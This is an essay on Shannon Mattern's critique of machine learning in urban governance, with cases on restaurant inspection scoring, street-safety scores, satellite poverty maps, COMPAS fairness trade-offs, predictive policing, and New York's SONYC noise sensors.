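# Shannon Mattern's critique of machine learning and AI in city government

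## Mattern's work and the claim that a city is not a computer

Shannon Mattern is a scholar of media, libraries and cities, and a long-standing critic of how governments and technology companies use data to run places. Mattern's main target is the smart city, which is managed with networked sensors, shared data and software that guides or makes decisions. Some of that software relies on machine learning, which finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Mattern accepts that such systems are useful for some jobs, but argues that a city and its inhabitants hold a great deal of knowledge that never becomes data, and that officials who rely on data alone stop noticing it. Mattern calls all of this knowledge, recorded or not, "urban intelligence".

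Mattern taught at The New School in New York from 2004 to 2022, where they directed the graduate programme in media studies and the undergraduate programme in anthropology, and then moved to the University of Pennsylvania. They are now Director of Creative Research at the Metropolitan New York Library Council (METRO), a non-profit network of hundreds of libraries and archives. They have held full professorships in media studies, anthropology and art history, according to METRO's profile, *Shannon Mattern*. In *Dr. Shannon Mattern Speaks at Friends of the Library Program*, the Mina Rees Library announced a March 2026 talk by Mattern on how AI has made it harder to point to trustworthy sources and give proper credit.

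Much of Mattern's writing on cities first appeared in *Places Journal*, an online journal of architecture, landscape and urbanism, where Monoskop's bibliography, *Shannon Mattern*, has them publishing from 2012. Four works matter most for the critique of AI in cities:

- "A City Is Not a Computer" (essay, February 2017), on the metaphor and its consequences.
- "Databodies in Codespace" (essay, April 2018), on what becomes of public life as the engineering of people and of cities converges.
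- "Urban Auscultation" (essay, April 2020), on listening to cities.
- *A City Is Not a Computer: Other Urban Intelligences* (book, August 2021).

The 2017 essay and the book share a title and a core argument, but the essay, reworked, is only one chapter of the book. A 2021 article about the book on A Daily Dose of Architecture Books, also titled *A City Is Not a Computer*, traces the chapters to *Places* essays from 2014 to 2018. Other chapters cover urban dashboards (screens that sum up a city in a handful of live indicators), public libraries and maintenance. The delay between the essays and the book let Mattern write about the pandemic and the social movements of 2020.

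The essay began as a commission for another volume. The editors asked for a chapter on the city as an information-processing machine, and Mattern essentially sent in the opposite, as they told Streetsblog USA's *Talking Headways Podcast*. Somebody then reminded Mattern of the architect Christopher Alexander's 1965 essay "A City Is Not a Tree", and the book opens with it. In Alexander's sense, a tree is a structure in which any two groups either have nothing in common or sit one inside the other, like departments in an organisation chart. Living cities have overlapping groups, a structure Alexander called a semilattice. For example, the same corner shop serves the school, the bus stop and the street.

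### What the software does

The philosopher Evan Selinger, in *It's Not What You Think* (2023), lists the data that smart cities collect on traffic, energy use, public safety, the economy, demography and healthcare. This data feeds software meant to spot patterns, predict outcomes and flag anomalies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives specific examples in *Smart Cities* (2025). Houston measures traffic flow with cameras and Bluetooth sensors and adjusts its signal timing to match, while other cities use licence-plate readers to find stolen cars. City officials and experts told the GAO of multiple benefits, but the agency also found that the technologies can be costly, that the benefits can be unclear and that the data may be sold.

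Chicago's restaurant inspections show how records become a score. The health department visits most food establishments twice a year, according to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), so the order of the visits determines how long a dirty kitchen goes unnoticed. The city had results from nearly 100,000 past inspections and could look up facts about each restaurant at the time it was inspected. Data-Smart City Solutions lists the facts that predicted trouble: earlier critical violations, a tobacco or alcohol licence, years in business, time since the last inspection, location, nearby complaints about garbage, nearby burglaries and the average high temperature over three days.

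A simple model of this kind gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded results as closely as possible. The model then scores restaurants whose next result is still unknown, and inspectors visit the highest-scoring ones first. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that in a two-month evaluation of this method, restaurants with critical violations were found about a week sooner.

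That is a real gain at little cost, since the same inspectors do the same work in a better order. But the model includes burglaries because they have tended to occur near restaurants that failed inspections, not because they spoil food. It also predicts the violations that inspectors write down, which are a proxy (a measurable feature used in place of one that is hard to measure) for the danger to people eating there.

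### From a metaphor to a built city

Mattern's 2017 essay in *Places Journal*, *A City Is Not a Computer*, starts from a question that the start-up investor Y Combinator asked in June 2016: "What should a city optimize for?" The firm was announcing New Cities, a research project on building cities from scratch. In the announcement, Cheung and Altman (2016) wrote that they were "seriously interested in building new cities" and thought they knew how to finance it. (Altman now runs OpenAI.) They also asked how to measure a city's effectiveness and what its key performance indicators should be.

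What Mattern calls the city-as-computer metaphor pictures the city as a machine for processing information and optimising results. She thinks the metaphor matters because people who picture the city this way choose technical models that suit a computer, and those models guide designers. The designs then shape what a government knows, how its politics work and finally what gets built.

Y Combinator's question shows how the first steps go. To optimise is to choose the possible design with the highest score on some measure. Suppose planners score each design as *a* × (short commutes) + *b* × (low rents) + *c* × (clean air). Software can search for the best design once somebody picks values for *a*, *b* and *c*, but those values determine how much clean air residents should give up for a cheaper flat. Planners must also operationalise each term, that is, turn a concept such as "clean air" into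 something they can measure, and anything they leave out of the formula has no effect on the score. Trade-offs that a council should debate become settings in the software. Mattern objects to this when they criticise models that "conveniently delegate critical, often ethical decisions to the machine".

New Cities is weak evidence for the later steps. Mattern concedes that after half a year the project had produced only two blog posts and one hire, Ben Huh, formerly of the humour site Cheezburger, whose stated goal was a repeatable system for "rapid cityforming". She also complains that Y Combinator hardly mentioned the planners and scholars who have worked on these questions for centuries. That is a little harsh, given that Cheung and Altman asked for applicants from architecture, ecology, politics and urban planning. The example does show that people with money and influence were talking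 this way. Similarly, Sidewalk Labs, the urban-technology company of Google's parent Alphabet, wanted a city built "from the internet up".

Mattern argues that the idea of the city as a computer appeals because it makes the mess of urban life look programmable. Earlier generations saw the city as a machine, then as an organism, then as a cyborg. Mattern draws a parallel with the psychologist Robert Epstein, who points out that people have explained the brain by whatever technology was impressive at the time, from hydraulics to automata to computers.

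### What a city knows

The essay's argument is less absolute than its title. Mattern takes much of their case from Lewis Mumford, the historian whose *The City in History* (1961) describes cities as places that store a culture and hand it on. When the wandering rulers of medieval Europe settled in capitals, they needed clerks, who produced deeds, tax records, passports and fines. This paperwork led to a new kind of building, the office block, and Giorgio Vasari's Uffizi in Florence (the name means "offices") became the template. More broadly, Mumford argued that monuments, archives, books and "orderly habits of association" let a city pass a complex culture from one generation to the next. Mumford thought the electronic storage of the day was "crude and limited" by comparison.

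Mumford's remark has aged badly as a claim about capacity, but he was also counting the people who interpret the records and add to them, and there the comparison still has some force. Mattern concludes that the city is "an information processor, to be sure, but it is also more than that". In an interview with Metropolis, *A New Book by Shannon Mattern Reveals the Consequences of 'Smart Cities'*, Mattern was even more relaxed, describing a city as a tree, a graft and a computer all at once. "Not only a computer" would therefore have been a more accurate title than "A City Is Not a Computer".

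So what is the "more"? The 2017 essay goes through several kinds of urban intelligence:

- **Archives** hold deeds, accounts and laws. Their gaps are informative too, because regimes have used archives to erase the people they conquered.
- **Libraries** make published material accessible and teach people to judge it for bias.
- **Museums** keep knowledge in the form of objects, and their choices about what to acquire and display are political.
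- **Performed knowledge** lives in dance, ritual, cooking, sport and speech. Mattern takes the idea from the performance scholar Diana Taylor. Much of it is tacit knowledge, shown in skill or habit that its holder cannot fully put into words.
- **Physical traces** include rust, shadows, the wear on a well-trodden staircase and the creaks of a battered bridge.

Mattern says that performed knowledge cannot be reduced to information or sent down a cable, and that understanding how a neighbourhood changes over generations takes a sensitivity beyond "mere computation". She asserts this more than she argues for it, and some of her examples support it better than others. Engineers can put a microphone on a creaking bridge or scan a worn stair. Libraries and archives digitise their holdings, and AI models now work with text, images and sound that would never have fitted into a 2017 city database.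 Cooking and ritual are stronger examples, since watching a film of a cook at work does not give the viewer the cook's manual skill.

Much of the claim that a city is not a computer holds if it is about what has been recorded. A model can learn only from the data it is given, and the local knowledge people gain by living or working in a place often doesn't reach anyone at city hall.

### Does anyone have to believe the metaphor?

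The engineers who ranked Chicago's restaurants for inspection probably did not think of the city as a computer, and they did not need to. They needed old inspection results and a reason to make some visits before others, and what the model misses depends on what those records contain. Mattern's own history supports this view, since the Uffizi, a clear case of information work changing the shape of a city, was built because clerks needed rooms.

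This weakens the step from metaphor to technical model. Showing that the metaphor has an effect would require two cities that bought similar software but had different ideas of what a city is and got different results, or at least testimony from the people who built the software. The essay relies on slogans and announcements. The rest of the argument, from technical model to design to politics, can stand without the metaphor. *The Smart Enough City* (MIT Press) makes that argument directly, saying that a smart city's technical infrastructure will do much to determine its social and political arrangements.

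The same book argues that although cars may not have been bound to harm cities, the belief that they were the key to urban progress was disastrous. That belief did its damage through the people who chose what to build. By analogy, the metaphor of the city as a computer matters most when mayors, funders and procurement officers believe it. Xun Wang, reviewing *A City Is Not a Computer*, reads Mattern in much this way, saying that the model's promise of order makes it easier for bureaucrats to accept and use. This claim is narrower than the one in the essay and easier to defend. It is also awkward for Mattern, because a city could drop the metaphor and still have every problem that comes from its data.

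### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers responded warmly, including in fields where one might expect resistance. Bert (2021), writing for civil engineers, thought the evidence supported the argument well. Scarlet Galvan, in *Book Reviews*, applied the dashboard chapter to academic libraries, where "key" performance indicators are really the ones that are easiest to measure, and remarked that no dashboard they had seen displays the work of maintaining it. Jennifer Clark made a mild complaint on behalf of planning. In a review that the bookseller The Nile excerpts, Clark suggested that planning could learn from the fields Mattern draws on, and that those fields could perhaps learn something about cities from planning.

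The architect Daniel Koehler raised the most searching objections in a 2022 review of *A City Is Not a Computer*. Koehler welcomes the ethical debate and agrees that smart-city schemes designed as master plans have repeatedly failed. But Koehler points out that a computer is a universal machine, able to store and process any kind of information, so Mattern's criticism applies to only one idea of a computer, the machine built for performance. Software also doesn't have to sort the world into trees. Google's PageRank, for example, works on a network, ranking web pages by the links between them. Koehler is right about what computers can do, but Mattern could reply that city governments usually buy a traffic system or an inspection model with a fixed list of inputs, rather than a universal machine.

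Koehler's counter-example is Google Home, an app with more than 100 million downloads that controls household devices. Google Nest has claimed that its energy-saving hints measurably cut cities' carbon emissions, without a control room or master plan. If so, that is a fair objection to treating all urban software as central command. But the emissions claim is the company's own, and a thermostat has a simpler task than a city government. It serves one goal for a household that chose it, whereas a city government has to settle disputes between people who want different things.

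Koehler also notes that the book begins and ends in New York, and wonders what would emerge if writers on cities dropped metaphors altogether. That question challenges Mattern's own remedy, which is another metaphor: grafting, the gardener's technique of joining a cutting to an established tree, as a model for adding computation to older ways of knowing. Hannah Hopkins, in a review of *A City Is Not a Computer*, finds this metaphor fruitful, and it does make clear that Mattern wants to keep the computers. It is less helpful to a health department that has time to inspect only one restaurant and an experienced inspector who disagrees with its ranked list.

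## What is lost when software scores people and places

In *Databodies in Codespace* (2018), Mattern wrote about researchers who wanted to measure almost everything about a person and the streets around them. Mattern worries that such measurement turns people and places into lists of attributes, and that officials then base decisions on those lists.

### The plan to measure 10,000 New Yorkers

The Human Project came out of two research centres at New York University, one focused on decision-making and the other, the Center for Urban Science and Progress, on city data. "Human" stood for Human Understanding through Measurement and Analytics. The researchers chose 100 "micro-neighborhoods" to represent the city and planned to follow 10,000 residents for 20 years or more. Mattern pieced together a likely protocol from papers and publicity after the project's leaders did not respond to interview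 requests. Volunteers might give blood, saliva and stool samples, take IQ and personality tests, open their tax and medical records, carry a phone that tracked their movements and wear a wristband that registered chemicals. Sensors at home could show which relatives spent time together. City data would add information about noise, trees, crime and air quality outside.

The Kavli HUMAN Project had a serious scientific case behind it. Its *Preliminary Study Design Report* (2015) points out that long-running studies of populations have nearly all been small, hand-crafted and aimed at a few questions fixed in advance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Introducing the Kavli HUMAN Project* compared the plan to the Human Genome Project. Mattern grants that such work could greatly improve public health.

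Mattern doubts that enough data can replace a theory, and cites the ethicist Celia Fisher, who warned that researchers working from correlations alone may blame a group's genes or culture for illness that public policy caused. If the data showed high asthma rates in one ethnic group, for example, an analyst with no record of where landlords and lenders had let that group live could easily mistake asthma for a trait of the group.

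The planned 20-year cohort study seems never to have got going. The Kavli HUMAN Project promised on its website to enrol the first volunteers in 2017, but in June of that year an Associated Press story on Medical Xpress (2017) gave 2018 as the start of recruitment. The project's director, the neuroeconomist Paul Glimcher, had also founded what is now Datacubed Health, which sells software for clinical trials. The company had no revenue when a new chief executive arrived in 2020, according to Brett's profile, *The Story of Datacubed Health*. So in their main example, Mattern is predicting the harms of a plan.

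A deeper objection draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who distinguished *what* a person is from *who* they are. A form can record what somebody is, such as their age, blood type, income or diagnosis. Who they are shows only in what they say and do among other people, and nobody can write it down at will. Mattern argues that measurement turns both people and habitats into "whats". A data ontology, the set of things and categories that a data system treats as existing, can include only "whats".

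As an objection to all measurement, this argument is too broad. A cardiologist needs to know what a patient is, and a cholesterol test isn't flawed because it misses the patient's character. The argument is stronger when Mattern applies Arendt to politics. A resident who speaks at a planning meeting can object to the question, change their mind or win over a neighbour. If officials instead infer that resident's preferences from browsing history and text messages, the resident supplies data without participating.

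### How a street gets a safety score

Streetscore, built by researchers at Harvard and MIT, is the best case for seeing how the reduction happens, because its steps are simple. It grew out of Place Pulse, an MIT website that showed visitors two Google Street View images and asked which looked safer, livelier, wealthier or more depressing. Something drops out at each stage:

1. A camera car photographs the street. The picture has no sound or smell, and it shows one moment in daylight.
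2. Online visitors choose the safer-looking of two pictures. Most have never been to either place. Nobody asks what they are afraid of, or for whom.
3. Software turns the choices into scores. It assumes that each image *i* has a hidden score *s*, and that the chance of a voter preferring image *i* to image *j* rises with *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. It then finds the scores that best fit the votes. A street that half the voters fear and half like can end up with the same middling score as one that everybody finds ordinary.
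4. A model learns which visual features go with high scores. If voters marked down shuttered shops, so will the model, whether or not shutters have anything to do with danger.
5. The model scores streets that no voter has seen. The people who live there have no say at any point.

The researchers accurately called the result *perceived* safety, and they put it to good use. Naik and colleagues (2017), in a paper that Mattern cites, compared street images taken years apart in five US cities and found that neighbourhoods dense with college-educated residents were more likely to improve in appearance. No team of interviewers could have covered so many streets, and in a study that large, many of the errors on single streets cancel out.

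A planner making a decision about one street may treat its perceived safety score of 4 out of 10 as a measure of actual danger, when the score reflects only strangers' impressions. Mattern quotes the media scholar Aaron Shapiro, who objects that such correlations pass for objective "social facts". Residents may know that a dim street is the safe way home because the grocer stays open until midnight, while a leafy one is deserted after dark.

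Newer work supports part of this critique. In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 people in five countries to judge street images, and recorded their demographic traits and personalities. Judgements varied with both. Models trained on the older global datasets also rated the images higher than these participants did on positive qualities such as beauty, and lower on negative ones. A better model could therefore predict how safe a street looks to older women in Lagos, say, instead of to an average website visitor, but a council would still have to decide whose fear to act on.

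### Poverty seen from a satellite

Mattern had made a similar argument about satellite images in *Mapping's Intelligent Agents* (2017). Aid agencies often lack recent household surveys in the places where they most need them. Lights at night are a common substitute, since richer areas tend to be brighter, but they are little help in distinguishing among places that are all dark. A Stanford team therefore trained a neural network to predict night-time brightness from daytime images. The network learned to detect visible features that go with wealth, such as roads, farmland and roofing material. The team then matched those features to survey results where surveys existed, and used the match to estimate poverty elsewhere. Jean and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2016 that the method explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic outcomes across five African countries.

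The estimate is impressive for one made from a picture taken from space, but it describes an area, and a roof doesn't show a household's debts or a parent too ill to work. The estimate can also be wrong. If a charity hands out metal roofs, for example, the village will look richer although nobody earns more. Mattern asks readers not to "equate the impoverished with the thatched roofs over their heads".

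Mattern calls this a useful avenue of research, but no substitute for talking to people before making policy. I think the case for satellite images is stronger than that, because an agency with one budget and forty districts often has only an out-of-date survey, or nothing, as the alternative.

 

Mattern compares these images with other ways of knowing a place. Navigators in the Marshall Islands made charts from sticks and shells that recorded how islands disturb the ocean swell, so that a trained sailor could sense land nearby. Aboriginal Australian songlines are oral maps that link stars to points on the ground. They tell how the nation came into being and also recorded trade routes. Neither fits easily onto a grid of coordinates, and Mattern argues that much is lost when scientists force such knowledge onto one.

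### Three different claims

Mattern tends not to distinguish here between the claims that the proxy is wrong, that relevant data are missing, and that some knowledge cannot be recorded. Each claim needs different evidence, and better software helps with each problem to a different degree.

A wrong proxy is the easiest problem to fix. Researchers can compare scores with what they find on the ground, then retrain the model or choose a better measure. How much a wrong proxy matters depends on how closely it tracks its target. In *Tree Thinking* (2021), Mattern criticises the Tree Equity Score, which combines tree cover and surface temperature with neighbourhood income, employment and other facts to show where American cities lack trees. Mattern thinks it reductive to sort places into "environmentally just or not", and fears that planting trees will become an easy substitute for harder political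 change. The second point is fair, but aerial images can show tree cover, and the score makes inequality visible. Mattern does not dispute the pattern, and in a 2023 talk at Columbia, covered in the New York Review of Architecture's *Midsummer Multitudes* (2023), described how urban tree canopy correlates with income, race and health.

Missing data are a harder problem, because a better model cannot reliably supply what nobody collected. Mattern's clearest example is in *How to Map Nothing* (2021). COVID-19 hit Black and Indigenous communities in the United States disproportionately, but many cities, counties and states omitted or under-reported race in their data, which made the pattern almost impossible to map. Activists at Data for Black Lives responded by demanding more data, along with testimony from Black health workers. This example counts against reading Mattern as an opponent of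 measurement.

Mattern's boldest claim is that some knowledge cannot be recorded, and her examples only half support it. A stick chart is a record, and so, in a way, is a song that people learn and pass on. These examples show that a coordinate grid is one format among several. The chart leaves out the sailor's ability to feel the swell, which is tacit knowledge, like a cook's manual skill. A model trained on every surviving chart might still help a navigator who had that ability.

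*How to Map Nothing* adds that some people don't want to be mapped, an argument the earlier essays barely make. Mattern draws on the anthropologist Audra Simpson's study of the Kahnawà:ke Mohawks, who may refuse to reveal protected or sacred knowledge. In *Synthetic Nights*, Reia (2026) applies a similar idea to cities after dark, where much of life is hidden or deliberately withheld, and argues for widening what counts as data. Widening it can conflict with respecting people's refusal to share, and better models make the conflict worse because they can infer from other records what somebody chose not to tell.

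### Are the predictions biased?

Mattern also says that Northpointe's risk-scoring software, COMPAS, "dramatically" overestimates the likelihood that Black defendants will reoffend. The source is *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into the software's use by courts in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score for future violent crime, even after adjusting for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk.

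Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everybody. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. If the software had systematically overestimated the risk for Black defendants, their rate should have been clearly lower than the rate for white defendants.

Both sides had their figures right. Take two groups of 100 people who differ in how many are arrested again, known as the base rate:

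| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Arrested again, among those labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Arrested again, among those labelled low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Labelled high risk, among those *not* arrested again | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

Each label means the same in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, and yet a harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why this is no accident. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of people labelled high risk who are arrested again, and *m* the share of those arrested again whom the software had labelled low risk. The false alarm rate is then

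*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the high-risk label is never wrong. A better model can't fix this unless its predictions are nearly perfect, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. When a judge is deciding whether to jail someone, the false alarms seem to me the more serious problem.

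Mattern's word "overestimate" still misdescribes what ProPublica found. The point is stronger when made about the base rate, which counts arrests rather than offences. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the score can pass Northpointe's test and still be unfair.

The same problem affects software that predicts where crime will happen, since it learns from police records. Lum and Isaac (2016) ran one such algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey estimates suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. That was a simulation, and field trials have had more favorable results. In Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that patrols guided by an algorithm were associated with an average 7.4% fall in crime, while patrols guided by human analysts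 had no clear effect. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) then found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of patrol. However, two of those three researchers had co-founded the company that sold the software, and the comparison shows only that the algorithm was no more skewed than the analysts it replaced.

Later evidence from ordinary use is much less favorable. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the same company's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that somebody later reported. Predictions for a small area and a single shift will usually miss, but a hit rate below half a percent gives a patrol officer little to go on. Inaccuracy was a more obvious problem in Plainfield than bias.

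### The case for more computation

*Solving Big Problems With Big Data* (Ramaswami, 2026) makes the opposing case. Ramaswami heads Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics, and used to run urban products at Sidewalk Labs. Ramaswami argues that health, transport, housing and climate form one network, and that scattered data keep cities "blind to their own complexity". Narrowing a road by two feet can change vehicle speeds, bus turnaround times, cycling safety, storm runoff and trade in the shops. Ramaswami says no one can trace all of those effects unaided, but people working with AI can.

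Mattern has no good answer to this limited point, because local knowledge of a street won't reveal how a change there affects a bus timetable five miles away. But most of Ramaswami's examples are things that instruments measure well, unlike an "unsafe street". Ramaswami also compares the promise of urban AI to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A laboratory can check a protein's shape, but a planner has no equivalent result to check a model against, because residents disagree about what a good neighbourhood is.

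Constantine Kontokosta, who led the Quantified Community project at the Center for Urban Science and Progress, offers a different reply, which is to let residents help design the research. He wanted to fit neighbourhoods with sensors and have software find each one's normal "pulse". Residents would collect data with their phones and check the results against what they saw. They would also identify problems worth studying and help interpret the findings. Mattern describes this approach with cautious approval. Involving residents could correct a bad proxy early, because somebody who lives on the street can say that the sensor is measuring the wrong thing. How well this works depends largely on whether residents can reject a research question or only help answer it.

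*Coding Urban Intelligences* (Gordon, Lees and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital twin for Boston's Fenway neighbourhood. A digital twin is normally a computer model of a real place that sensor data keep up to date. This one would use AI agents and draw on conversations among residents instead of sensor feeds, and its designers would deliberately leave it incomplete. The proposal is a direct attempt to bring in local knowledge, and leaving the model unfinished is a sensible guard against mistaking it for the neighbourhood. But the model can hold only what people are able and willing to say, and those with time to talk may not be typical. The proposal also offers no evidence yet that a council would decide anything differently. *Urban futures in the mirror of technology* (Knopf and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins in Boston, Namur and Munich and found that people build them together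 with ideas about how a city ought to be governed, which applies to a twin made from conversation too.

### Algorithms first, then local inquiry

Mattern's remedy in *Databodies in Codespace* is more moderate than the criticism before it. They suggest using algorithms "to identify areas and issues of concern", and then investigating with "more diverse, localized qualitative methods". Once the scores are mapped, researchers would ask where the data came from, what history lies behind them and what residents think of the result. Mattern wants humanists involved throughout, from choosing whom to study to turning the findings into policy.

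In *Mapping's Intelligent Agents*, Mattern describes the St. Louis Map Room, a project in a closed middle school. Robots plotted streets and landmarks on sheets ten feet square, and community groups drew what they knew about the city on top. Later visitors could project official data or historic maps over the drawings and look for connections.

If a city department uses an algorithm to choose which places to visit, it never discovers the ones wrongly scored as fine. An aid agency using a satellite poverty map could look for such errors by sending interviewers to a random sample of the other villages as well as to those marked as poor. The extra visits cost money and will mostly find nothing wrong, so they are easy to cut from a budget.

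## Machines that listen to the city

Mattern published *Urban Auscultation; or, Perceiving the Action of the Heart* in *Places Journal* in April 2020, when lockdowns had made many cities strangely quiet. Auscultation means listening to a body to diagnose it, as with a stethoscope, and Mattern extends the word to cities. The essay examines machine listening, the use of software, usually trained on labelled recordings, to detect and classify sounds. Like a street image or a satellite picture, a sound is often a proxy for something else. But Mattern is at least as interested in how a new listening instrument shifts authority by changing what counts as evidence and who may judge it.

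### From the stethoscope to the sound meter

Until the nineteenth century, doctors relied mostly on what they saw and what patients told them. Listening to the chest had little point while people blamed illness on an imbalance of humours rather than a fault in a particular organ. Then the French physician René Laennec, unwilling to lay his ear on a young woman's chest, rolled paper into a tube and heard her heart better than he ever had with his bare ear. In his treatise of 1819 he argued for listening through instruments, and his followers catalogued the body's sounds and what each one indicated. The patient's account began to matter less than what a trained listener could hear.

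About a century later, instruments also began to replace the human ear in measuring city noise. With an early audiometer, the operator turned down a reference tone until the street noise masked it, so the reading still depended on the operator's hearing. The later acoustimeter used a microphone and an indicator instead. Surveyors used these devices in the 1920s to measure noise in London, New York, Chicago and Washington in decibels. Rogers Galt of Bell Labs, who reviewed the surveys in 1930, warned that whether a sound counts as noise also depends on how long it lasts, who makes it, whom it disturbs and whether people think it necessary. A decibel reading leaves out most of these factors, but officials took noise seriously as a health problem only once someone could measure it.

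Mattern cites Leonardo Cardoso's study of São Paulo for the idea that the meter replaced the ear as the authority on noise. One of Mattern's footnotes suggests the replacement was only partial. In many cities a resident can support a complaint by testifying that a neighbour's bass causes headaches, even if the bass hardly registers on a meter.

### How New York's sound sensors work

Sounds of New York City (SONYC), a research project led from New York University, added a classifier to the meter. *SONYC* (Bello, Silva and colleagues, 2018) explains why the city might want one. New Yorkers had made more than 2.3 million noise complaints to 311, the city's complaint line, since 2010. About 50 inspectors handled complaints about fixed sources such as construction and ventilation, and they took more than five days on average to respond. The complaints were also a skewed sample. Health officials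 had found that traffic, sirens and construction disturbed people most, and that poor and unemployed residents were among the most exposed. But callers to 311 complained more about parties, music and loud talk, and people in Manhattan were more than twice as likely to complain as people in other boroughs.

Mattern does not discuss that skew, but it is the best argument for the sensors. A microphone records a street whether or not its residents have the time or confidence to complain.

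Each SONYC sensor is a microphone attached to a small computer, built from about $80 worth of parts. It measures loudness continuously and records ten-second clips at random intervals for use as training material. By 2019 the network had gathered 35 years' worth of audio, according to *The life of a New York City noise sensor network* (2019). Volunteers listened to a small sample online and marked which sounds they heard from a fixed list. *SONYC-UST-V2* (Cartwright, Cramer and colleagues, 2020) describes 23 specific sounds in eight classes: engines, machinery impacts, other impacts, powered saws, alert signals, music, human voices and dogs. A classifier trained on the labelled clips can report, for example, a jackhammer on a particular block at two in the morning. If the reports and the 311 complaints form a pattern, the city can send an inspector.

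The list of sound classes is a data ontology that anyone can read. It includes dogs but no other animals, and it has no class for rain. The researchers developed it with the city's Department of Environmental Protection to cover frequent causes of complaints, so it partly reproduces the complaint line's skew, although it also includes engines and sirens.

Even with a fixed list, people disagreed about what they were hearing. Three volunteers labelled each clip, and their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For a subset of clips, pairs of researchers labelled the sounds separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. Measured against those agreed labels, a classifier scored 0.92 out of 1 for human voices but only 0.22 for dogs, while the volunteers scored 0.79 for dogs. The classifier was deliberately simple and dates from 2020,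 so its scores are a poor guide to current software. The disagreement between listeners is a more lasting problem, because the "correct" label for a faint rumble is whatever they agree on.

In the project's pilot study, Bello and colleagues compared noise complaints made to the city's 311 line over 11 months around Washington Square with measurements from 17 nearby sensors. For 94% of complaints about after-hours construction, they found evidence of a potential violation, meaning a sound at least 10 decibels above the background. City inspectors had observed no violation in 89% of such cases and had issued no tickets. The inspectors usually came days late, and the researchers saw people quieten down when an inspection crew appeared. Some of the builders may have had permits for night work. Even so, the sensor data supported the residents' local knowledge against the official record, contrary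 to what Mattern's argument would lead one to expect.

However, a simple loudness threshold picked out those events, and the team sorted them by source afterwards. The pilot also looked back at old complaints, and neither paper reports an inspection that the classifier prompted. National Science Foundation funding ran from August 2016 to July 2021, according to Arora, in *CPS*. In NYU's *New York City fines drivers for noisy vehicles thanks to sound meters*, SONYC's lead investigator, Juan Pablo Bello, says COVID-19 interrupted the plan to record routine city life, so the team recorded the lockdown instead. NYU VIDA's laboratory page, *SONYC*, still lists the project as active. The city does use sound meters, the older instrument, to fine drivers of noisy vehicles.

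### Zoning by threshold

SONYC's designers hoped that better information would give builders, drivers and neighbours "credible incentives for self-regulation". Mattern connects that hope with performance zoning. Ordinary zoning specifies which activities are allowed where, so a workshop cannot open on a residential street. Performance zoning allows any activity that stays below set limits for noise, emissions and other measurable effects, which means a quiet workshop could open almost anywhere.

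Mattern worries that if sensors enforced noise limits, residents would start to adjust their behaviour to the sensors. Mattern borrows the word "panacousticon" for such a city. It comes from the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates cannot tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. A family might cut short a birthday party that no neighbour minded, because the microphone on the lamp post would register it.

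But every noise law is meant to make people regulate themselves, and most residents would welcome less construction noise at night. Mattern therefore needs to explain why automatic enforcement is worse than a rule and an inspector. One reason is that a neighbour or a police officer can choose to ignore the noise from a wedding. Another is that the thresholds can be unfair. New York's limit is 10 decibels above the background, which means 60 decibels on a street where the background is 50, but 80 on a street where it is 70. People who already live with the most noise have to put up with more. The pilot also calculated the background as a moving average over two hours, so a compressor that ran steadily all night would become part of the background. An inspector could notice either problem, while a sensor network would apply the rule as written. But SONYC did not test whether residents changed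 their behaviour, and the panacousticon remains a prediction.

### Microphones that detect anger

Mattern's second main case is software from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence that is supposed to detect aggression in voices. Schools, hospitals and prisons buy microphones and security cameras with the software built in. It divides sound into short frames, dozens per second, and gives each one an aggression score between 0 and 1. The score depends on acoustic features other than volume, and the words spoken don't affect it. If the score stays above a chosen threshold for long enough, the software alerts security staff.

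Reporters at ProPublica bought one of the microphones and tested it on students at two high schools in 2019. Kao and Gillum report in *Methodology* that the software triggered 565 times during about two hours of group recording, mostly of party games with no aggression. Screams and shouts caused most of the false alarms, but laughter, cheering and loud discussion also set it off. When pairs of students acted out aggressive screams and shouts, it triggered for 30 out of 65. It tended to ignore high-pitched shrieks, and the only speaking voices that triggered it in the paired tests were girls' voices. Acted anger may differ from real anger, and Kao and Gillum describe the test as a first exploration that does not measure how often the device fails in use.

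Some customers valued the software. ProPublica's *The Unproven, Invasive Surveillance Technology Schools Are Using to Monitor Students* (2019) quotes the security director of a South Carolina school district, who hoped it would get staff to fights sooner, although a loud "happy birthday" had also set it off. An official at a Florida hospital said the software had detected aggressive behaviour before staff could press a panic button. Mattern writes that some customers told ProPublica the products had become "indispensable". In the ProPublica story, that word comes from a 2007 study that a company researcher co-wrote about a Dutch trial.

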